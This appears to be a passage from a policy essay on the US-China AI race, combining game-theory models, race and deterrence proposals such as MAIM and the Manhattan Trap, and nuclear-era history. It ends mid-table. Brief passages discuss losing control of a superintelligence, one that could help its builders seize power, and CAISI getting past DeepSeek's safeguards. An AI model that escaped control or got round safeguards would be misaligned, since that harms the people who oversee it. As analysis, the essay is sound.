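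Jervis's worlds cover harm from attack but leave out the danger that most concerns people who see AI as a shared hazard. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the danger lies in building and using the technology itself, and a disaster harms every state. The first atomic bomb raised this kind of fear in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear reaction might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely and went ahead, partly because they feared that Germany was building a bomb too. Some of them were still worried when they tested the bomb three years later.

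### A race with a shared catastrophe

A simple game helps show how shared danger changes the dilemma. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. The prize, V, is everything an AI lead brings, including protection against the rival's use of AI. A state that races alone takes the whole prize, and if both make the same choice they split it. In a catastrophe, each state would lose L. The probability of a catastrophe is p0 if neither races, p1 if one does and p2 if both do. Each state's expected payoffs are as follows.

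| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | V/2 − p0L | −p1L |
| **Race** | V − p1L | V/2 − p2L |

Holding back is better for a state when the extra expected harm that its own racing would cause it is more than half the prize. If the other state holds back, this means V/2 − p0L > V − p1L, or (p1 − p0)L > V/2. If the other state races, it means −p1L > V/2 − p2L, or (p2 − p1)L > V/2.

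In this example, which uses invented numbers, the prize is worth 100 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent if neither state races, 8 percent if one does and 10 percent if both do. The columns below differ only in the size of the catastrophe.

| | L = 500 | L = 1,000 | L = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 45 | 40 | 20 |
| Race while the other holds back | 60 | 20 | −140 |
| Hold back while the other races | −40 | −80 | −240 |
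| Both race | 0 | −50 | −250 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is always better |

At 500, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0, although each could have had 45 if neither had raced. Telling them that AI is dangerous won't help, because the payoffs already include the danger.

At 3,000, racing would add 60 to a state's expected losses and gain it only 50, so each state should hold back even if the other races, with no need for a treaty or trust.

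The case in between is a stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, which they all want most, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. With L at 1,000, both states like mutual restraint best. But a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because losing 50 is better than losing 80. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. That threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse, from 85 percent at an L of 800 to 10 percent at 2,000.

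So the shared-hazard framing is a claim about L and the probabilities. Its supporters think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and that racing makes it enough more likely, for the added risk to outweigh half the prize. The competitive-defeat framing amounts to denying this. Because the choice depends on how much racing adds to the danger, somebody who thinks a catastrophe is likely whatever governments do has no reason, in this game, to give up the prize.

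In the stag hunt, each side must also believe that the other accepts the framing. Suppose A puts the harm at 1,000 and B puts it at 500. B will race whatever A does, and if A knows this, it should race too. Both sides will also race if each privately puts the harm at 1,000 but thinks the other puts it at 500. A president therefore needs to do more than convince his own public that AI is a shared danger.

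Governments sometimes don't consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and recommended building. It never considered what would happen if neither did. Washington's three questions after Kimi K3 also left out mutual restraint.

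The result also depends on where the danger comes from. In the numbers above, the first state to race adds seven percentage points of risk and the second adds only two, which fits a danger that comes mostly from anyone building the system at all. If the danger came mainly from the pressure of a close contest, the second state could add more risk than the first. With a harm of 1,000 and a probability of 3 percent instead of 8 when one state races, each state does best by racing if the other holds back and by holding back if the other races. This is the game of chicken, in which the shared danger would reward the state that committed itself first or looked more reckless, because the other would then have to give way.

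A game played once is also a poor model of a rivalry that lasts for years. Jervis notes that even in a prisoner's dilemma, players who expect to repeat the game indefinitely have reasons to cooperate, because each can respond to cheating in later rounds. This improves the prospects for cooperation in the first column's case, though less so if either side expects one breakthrough to decide the race for good.

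### What rivals know about each other

The game fixes the danger of racing in advance, but real developers also decide how many precautions to skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

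A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team skips precautions until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting. Danger therefore increases with more rivals or more enmity and decreases with a larger μ.

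The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when neither team knows either team's capability. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead of the other, so it is careful when the gap is wide and reckless when it is narrow. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, this raises the risk in the top row but lowers it in the bottom row, where the teams dislike each other less. When every team's capability is known to all, adding competitors raises the risk. In the top row, it goes from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

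In this model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so a better score only improves a team's odds. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost settles the race. In other races, public knowledge is safer on the whole, because rivals compete less hard when they learn that they are far apart. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

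This matters after a foreign breakthrough, when governments want to know how wide the gap is. If joint testing had shown that Kimi K3 was only a few weeks behind, both sides might have skipped precautions. Governments that want to share information about AI would do better to start with their models' failures than with their capabilities, though a single test often reveals both.

In a draft marked as preliminary, Stafford and colleagues let each of the two states choose, in every period, whether to deploy the technology or keep learning how to use it safely. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. When enmity is moderate, or the weaker state is far behind, the weaker state stays out of the race, and the danger grows if it catches up. When enmity is high and the weaker state is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety to have a chance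 of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. They compare this to the end of a running race, where the runner tempted to cheat is the one who is behind but still has a chance.

A small lead may be the most dangerous kind for a government that wants to hold a hostile rival back. The case for acceleration, including the claim that a lead allows time for safety, holds only if the lead is wide enough to discourage the rival.

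Their other surprising result is that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, neither state deployed its most powerful version at the outset if the risk of disaster from doing so was above about 20 percent. When that risk fell below 17 percent, both always deployed it, and the overall chance of disaster rose. Only a larger improvement in safety brought the overall chance back down. If this applies to AI, governments that share safety methods without also agreeing on limits to deployment could lose some or all of the benefit.

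Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes one possible bargain. The weaker state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Both may keep to the deal without anyone to enforce it. But when the rewards of being first are high, whether the deal works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

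### When nobody knows where the danger begins

All these models give the players exact probabilities, which real governments don't have. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested what people do without them, using a game about climate change. They found that a known danger threshold could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, and that groups then usually avoided the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference. But when players did not know where the threshold was, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

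In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the same two economists looked at how much uncertainty people can tolerate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the experiment's design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of ten played once. Each player had €31, of which €11 could be spent on up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each player, but if the group bought too few, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

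| Number of chips the group needed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | 40% |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | 0% |

The collapse follows from how little one more chip is worth to its buyer when the threshold is uncertain. If the group has 149 chips and knows it needs 150, the last one costs its buyer at most €1 and saves that person €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by only about 1 in 100. That is worth about 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. A €1 chip therefore loses its buyer money, although it is worth about €2 to the group of ten. If the range is 145 to 155, the chip is worth about €1.50 to the buyer, so buying it makes sense again. If the range is 140 to 160, it is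 worth about 80 cents, which is less than it costs.

Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, wrote that when states know where the threshold is, "nature herself enforces an agreement". With AI, nobody knows how capable a model must be, or how little testing it must have had, before a catastrophe becomes likely. Informed opinions differ by far more than the narrow range in which some of the groups succeeded, so a laboratory in either country can always tell itself that one more training run will probably be fine.

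A newer experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues is slightly more hopeful. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40 to contribute or keep over ten rounds. Some groups knew that they needed to contribute $120 between them. Others knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Of the groups that knew the target, 90 percent contributed at least $120, compared with 30 percent of those that stayed uncertain, 40 percent of those given a rough warning, and 70 percent of those given a precise one of $108 to $132. With ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be chance, but the precise warning clearly made people contribute more. Better shared knowledge of AI's dangers, which might come from joint testing, could have a similar effect if it were precise enough.

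They also note that in earlier experiments, when the threshold was uncertain, people pledged less than the share their own proposals called for and then paid less than they had pledged. This is a reason for some caution about international statements on AI risk.

These players had small sums at stake, and none gained when another lost. Rival governments might do worse because they can gain from each other's losses, but they can also punish cheating, negotiate for years and send inspectors, none of which the players could do.

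### A rival that wants dominance

The discussion so far has assumed that both states want much the same things. The strongest doubts about the shared-hazard framing come from people who think the rival wants something else. The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes security-seeking states, which want to keep what they have, from greedy ones, which would expand even if they were safe. The security dilemma explains why security-seeking states compete when they don't need to, but if the rival is greedy, there may be no misunderstanding to clear up.

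In the game, a greedy state is one that puts a higher value on the prize. Suppose B values the lead at 200 while A still values it at 100. At an L of 1,000, where A would hold back if it trusted B, B does better by racing whatever A does. A is then right to race, since B would exploit any restraint. But if the catastrophe is worse, with L at 3,000, even B would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Even a country that wants to dominate the world needs the world to survive, so a shared hazard gives it some reason for restraint that an ordinary appeal for disarmament does not.

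In practice, A can't tell which kind of state B is. Offensive realists, who hold that great powers can never be sure of one another's intentions, conclude that a state must assume the worst. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, replied that a security-seeking state can reveal itself through a costly signal, a concession that a greedy state would be unwilling to make. He applied the idea to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded Western governments that the Soviet Union had changed.

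*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the objection to reassuring a rival through concessions as a "Goldilocks problem". A greedy state will also make a small concession and cheat later when more is at stake, while a security-seeking state will be too frightened to make a large one. Kydd's answer was that there is always a size in between that only the security-seeking state will make, because both kinds of state lose equally when exploited, but only the greedy one gives up a gain by cooperating.

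That size can be calculated from the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes's version. Each state gets −1 if it cooperates and the other cheats, and 0 if both cheat. A security-seeking state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating a partner who cooperates. For a greedy state, the last two payoffs are reversed. The states deal with each other twice, and the first deal is smaller. Suppose each thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the other is security-seeking. If the first deal is less than 40 percent as important as the second, a greedy state will cooperate in it to set up a bigger betrayal. If it is more than about 67 percent as important, a security-seeking state won't risk cooperating. In between, only security-seeking states cooperate in the first deal, so they can recognise each other. At a 10 percent chance, the first deal must be between 20 and 25 percent as important as the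 second, so more mistrustful rivals can still find a suitable first step but have to judge its size much more exactly.

When Yoder and Haynes ran the game in a laboratory, signals worked best at middling stakes, as the model predicted. But players cooperated much less often than it predicted, even the most convincing signals left considerable doubt, and low initial trust did more harm than Kydd's theory implies. The results support Kydd's account of how reassurance works, but also the realists' view that it is hard to achieve.

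In AI, a gesture is weak evidence of peaceful intent if a state seeking dominance could make it while giving up little. Such a state would give up almost nothing by calling for AI to remain under human control, as Xi did after Kimi K3's release, or by testing its own models for accidents, since it wants them to work. It would give up a great deal by accepting a limit on the size of training runs, but a security-seeking state would also lose a great deal if it accepted the limit and its rival cheated. Neither could easily tell from outside whether the other was complying. Letting inspectors into data centres would help each side check, but the inspectors might also learn how to build a better model.

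## The case for acceleration

A government that cannot tell what its rival wants, or check what that rival is building, may decide that it is safest to be stronger. The Trump administration based its AI policy on this view. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), opens by describing AI as a race for "global dominance". Many Americans agree that their country should lead.

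Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more defensive version of the argument on 20 November 2026. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He had just returned from a summit where Trump and Xi discussed military AI, and he thought the two countries could agree on some limits and still compete.

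People who favour acceleration make four main claims: the leader sets the rules, a lead leaves time for safety, defenders need the best models, and a rival in the lead will not hold back. Somebody can accept one of these and doubt the others.

### What a lead can buy

The Action Plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also wants Washington to use its lead to spread American AI abroad, and quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on a "duty to promote American technological leadership". If foreign banks and ministries build their systems on American models, they also get American safeguards, and changing suppliers later is expensive. CAISI easily got past DeepSeek's safeguards in 2025, so foreign adoption of American models could prevent some harm.

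But a leading country can set rules for its customers more easily than for a rival. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused and kept working on its own bomb. A country that is behind may see the leader's rules as a way to keep it behind.

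A lead could also give a country more time to work on safety. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024 about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his idea that a country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by doing extra safety work when it matters most. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The argument has some merit. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face incident, which would have been a harder decision with a competitor a week behind.

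How much a country can do with a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, cite Sam Altman's suggestion that AI might do a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace. But new problems of control would also appear ten times as fast, and people would still have only six months to solve them. Six months would be enough only if AI could also do much of the safety work reliably.

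Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on someone deciding to use the lead to slow down. An American company that pauses can lose customers to another American company, however far behind China is. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. That is a bit harsh, since the Action Plan calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but the Plan sets no point at which developers should slow down. Rendall and colleagues' stronger objection is that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence first, and that Washington could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

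Bessent's claim about defence is the most practical of the four. A model that finds flaws in software is more useful to defenders if they have it before attackers do. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so American companies can use their newest models to repair software before models with similar abilities are free to download. If the United States fell behind, attackers might have such models before defenders do.

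Acceleration gives defenders better tools but not necessarily more time, because attackers also get more powerful tools sooner if open-weight models stay as far behind the leading models as they are now. A few months' warning helps much less in biology, where a new vaccine needs trials and factories, than in software, where a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Defenders also need access to the models. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents, even though better American models existed.

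Sarah Kreps, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, gives a different reason for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence arrives, when neither country knows what the other has and either may miscalculate, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that companies under competitive pressure already cut corners on safety and security, and that the damage will grow as models improve. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a faster race could easily be more secretive, because a government that expects the winner to dominate the loser has a strong reason to hide its progress.

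### Would a rival in front hold back?

A country that is behind in AI loses little by calling for a freeze, which would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but it would lose a great deal from a freeze once it was in front. Americans who distrust Beijing therefore expect China to stop supporting global limits if it takes the lead, leaving Washington with little to bargain with. The American Enterprise Institute made a similar argument when it opposed a moratorium on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

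Chinese officials can say the same about the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's boast, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." If leaders never show restraint, Beijing has good reason to catch up before it agrees to anything.

A model by Roussel and colleagues casts some doubt on the claim. In the model, two states, one of them ahead, each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses stops contributing to that risk but slows its own progress. The model has four possible results, depending on how large the lead is and how bad the states think a catastrophe would be.

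| Name | The leader | The state behind | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think a catastrophe would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Does what it expects the other to do | Does what it expects the other to do | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader is likely to win anyway, and the other sees a small chance to overtake it |
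| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |

Under Subversion, the state in front is the careful one because its lead gives it room to be. China might therefore be readier to slow down with a clear lead than when a few weeks behind, provided it feared a catastrophe enough. The model can't show that China would fear one that much. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of researchers, but the model's results depend mostly on how much each government fears losing control, which such surveys can't measure.

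It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the people promoting this story are almost all linked to the United States. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which would be odd if it thought it was in a race for survival. Wu's announcement and Kimi K3 show that Chinese companies want to build very capable AI, but they can want this without a secret government programme behind them. China might also start such a programme because it believes the American story.

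A country has a good reason not to stop alone if its rival can't be trusted to follow. That reason doesn't count against limits that bind both countries and that each can check, which are mostly what supporters of the shared-hazard framing ask for.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs behind such a project are reasons not to start it. Anyone who wants to race to superintelligence must believe that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these two beliefs.

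One danger of racing to build superintelligence is war. If American superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear forces, Beijing would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Beijing might not attack if it didn't know what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The project would be hard to hide because it would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. Beijing might also hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying makes things worse, because an American lead isn't worth much if China can steal it, and protecting it from theft gives China more reason to use force.

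Another danger is loss of control. A system able to overpower every army would be the worst one to lose control of. It would probably have to improve very suddenly to give a decisive advantage, so its makers would have little time to test their controls. The last danger is that the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman give a hypothetical example of why a state might race anyway. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, the United States takes less risk by building it.

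The other two dangers can reverse that answer. Suppose that war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home each have a 10 percent chance, an invented number like those in their example, and are equally disastrous. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so racing has a 27 percent chance of disaster, compared with 20 percent for holding back. But if war and a seizure of power are each only 5 percent likely, the risk of racing falls to about 19 percent, and racing is again the better choice. The argument needs estimates of these risks, and Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate how likely loss of control is.

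They describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, which would make it best to hold back whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do so. This is why they say compliance checks can be far from perfect. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 percent. In two of Roussel and colleagues' four results, at least one state races, so beliefs about superintelligence alone don't guarantee a trust dilemma.

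Katzke and Futerman's critique applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. They acknowledge that most American policy aims at a general technological lead. Bessent could want that lead without believing that superintelligence would defeat China. James Fearon, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could never properly test its plan, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, there is less reason both to race and to attack.

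Rendall and colleagues also doubt that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction would start a war over it, although those leaders might change their minds if a rival's AI clearly began to improve itself very quickly. The danger at home is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because a president who expected to control the system might not mind having more power.

Katzke and Futerman are perhaps too hopeful that inspectors checking an agreement could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. They borrow the theory behind this from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, but Vaynman and Volpe argue in the Perry World House and RAND collection that military and civilian AI are so intertwined that inspectors would have to look into both countries' military and economic secrets. OpenAI and Moonshot sell their most capable public models to ordinary customers, which fits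 Vaynman and Volpe's view better.

Even so, *The Manhattan Trap* raises a problem for people who want a race to superintelligence. The more decisive the advantage from winning would be, the more reason China would have to use force, and the worse it would be to lose control.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer a third option. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They reject leaving developers alone, a moratorium, and an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and they want governments to turn that threat into a stable system of deterrence. They call this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction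 of the Cold War.

The threat would begin with spying and cyberattacks on data centres and could end with physical strikes. To keep it under control, governments would tell each other in advance what would provoke them and how they might escalate. They would build data centres far from cities and let rivals see roughly what each project was doing.

Besides deterrence, which is for superpowers, the strategy includes nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and reckless states, partly by tracking advanced chips. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, Hendrycks said that this part was not aimed at other superpowers and that "you might even want to coordinate with China". He also warned that cutting China off from chips altogether might encourage it to invade Taiwan, where factories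 make many of the most advanced ones. Competitiveness means making more chips at home, adopting AI in the armed forces, and managing its effects on jobs. The strategy treats misuse as a shared hazard and state power as a contest that fear is meant to keep within limits.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, find the comparison with nuclear weapons misleading. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and it is hard to say which one justifies sabotage. A country could rebuild a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere. The threat of sabotage might also not be believable, because American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China might decide that attacking an American AI project was too risky.

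Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance, so it doesn't need the certain retaliation that nuclear deterrence does. They also propose drawing a red line at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human researchers. They think getting from there to superintelligence would take months or years, leaving rivals time to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this assumes there is a stage of progress that outsiders can both detect and stop before it is too late. Its author, David Abecassis, thinks the process could take only days or weeks. It may also be hard to see when a country crosses the line. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents already do a crucial share of AI engineering, and an outsider would struggle to tell when the last human researcher was no longer needed.

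A foreign breakthrough is a good test of how well rivals can monitor each other's AI progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold recalls that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. They could count chips and data centres, but much of R1's progress came from better methods. He worries that a government could miss a real breakthrough, or that it could see a rival buying chips for ordinary online services, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack for no reason.

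It is also unclear why the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a country that stops its programme loses it, just as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still push countries to use safer methods and spend resources on protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to slow progress at best, and fear that it could lead to military escalation.

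Sabotage would have been of little use against Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights, because an attack on the company's computers would have left every downloaded copy untouched. MAIM may have some value against a huge, visible project to build superintelligence, but it does little about a capable model that anyone can already run.

Other researchers would rather make countries less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival gains less by reaching AGI first or by attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and reassurance. A July 2026 RAND analysis suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it manages AI accidents better. If so, there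 is less reason to fear coming second than advocates of acceleration usually assume.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, several years before most American officials expected it. Some scientists, including Edward Teller, wanted to regain the lead with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. The General Advisory Committee, scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met in October under J. Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed a crash programme.

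Six of them thought the United States should never build the bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested first inviting other countries to promise not to build one. They thought instruments would probably detect a Soviet test even without inspectors, and that existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. In Jervis's terms, they believed the country could withstand being cheated. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January 1950, without first proposing the promise to Moscow.

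The United States tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less advanced bomb in 1953 and one of comparable design in November 1955, so the American lead lasted about three years. That lead did not let the United States set the rules, and both countries ended up with far more destructive weapons.

Nobody knows whether Moscow would have matched American restraint on the hydrogen bomb, because nobody proposed it. Soviet physicists had started work on the bomb in 1948, before Truman's decision to pursue one. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, which is strong evidence that some rivals will not reciprocate. But Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because it had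 plenty of atomic bombs and could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test.

Being ahead also didn't prevent accidents. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout reached people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

The comparison with AI fails in several respects. Fermi and Rabi's proposal relied on very large explosions being hard to hide, but a company can finish training a model without another country detecting it. Companies also sell AI models and lose income when they hold them back, whereas the hydrogen bomb earned nobody any money. Finally, an AI system can choose its own methods, unlike a bomb. The 1950 decision was mostly about what the rival state might do with a weapon, so it is a better guide to state use of AI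 than to misalignment.

### Sputnik and Geneva

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, Americans worried that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could also carry a bomb to their cities. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund science and language teaching. The Pentagon set up the research agency now called DARPA, which later funded the beginnings of the internet. This response did the country a lot of good, and it is what Marc Andreessen had in mind when he called R1 a Sputnik moment.

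The shock also led to a serious mistake. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it built up its missile force anyway, and the Soviet Union spent much of the 1960s catching up. Governments that act on the first estimates of a rival's AI could make the same mistake, and after Kimi K3 those estimates differed by months.

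Sputnik also made cooperation slightly easier. President Eisenhower responded by bringing independent scientists into the White House, and some of them told him that compliance with a nuclear test ban might be verifiable. In 1958 he proposed that experts from both sides study the question. Scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva that July and August. They agreed that around 170 stations on land and ten ships could detect most nuclear explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

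The next day, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and suspend American tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961. Later data showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Arguments over this problem and over inspections helped prevent a complete ban. But in 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without entering each other's territory.

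The Americans spent heavily while negotiating, and they held the Geneva talks when many of them believed they were behind. This counts against the idea that a country must secure its lead before it can negotiate. It doesn't show that Sputnik caused the test ban, because fallout from earlier nuclear tests had already turned many people against testing. The Geneva experts also had an easier job than AI testers would. A seismograph can record an explosion thousands of miles away without revealing how to build a bomb, but examining a closed AI model usually requires its owner's help. Open-weight models are an exception, since a rival can test them without that help.

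### Which dangers acceleration can reduce

Acceleration is most useful for countering the rival state's own use of AI. Better American AI could help the United States detect Chinese attacks, protect its networks and avoid depending on Chinese technology. But China may accelerate in response, so some of the benefit could be temporary.

Acceleration can reduce some misuse by non-state actors if defenders get new models first and use the head start well. It helps less where repairs are slow, as in biology, and it can give attackers dangerous capabilities sooner if open-weight models stay close behind the leading models.

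Acceleration alone does little to prevent accidents, because overtaking China would not make Chinese models safer. A faster American laboratory might develop better safety methods, or give the United States time to use them, but only if somebody funds the work and is willing to slow down.

The two officials in the earlier example would therefore judge the same policy differently. Suppose acceleration cut the harm from B's state use by a quarter, but hurried B's developers enough to raise the harm from accidents and misuse by a tenth. Acceleration would remove 2.5 points of danger and add 5 on the first official's estimates, but remove 11 and add 1.1 on the second's. Neither calculation includes accidents with country A's own models, which acceleration would also make more likely.

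## Joint evaluation of advanced models

A government can learn how a rival's models behave by testing them, but not by racing ahead. Some kinds of testing need nobody's permission. Joint evaluation ranges from two allies trying out a rival's public model to inspectors visiting the rival's data centres. Options that give a clearer view of the danger usually require revealing more in return.

| Step | What a government learns | What it exposes | What it must trust |
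|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside testing:** testing a rival's released model without its help | What the public version can do and what it refuses to do | Nothing about its own models | Nothing |
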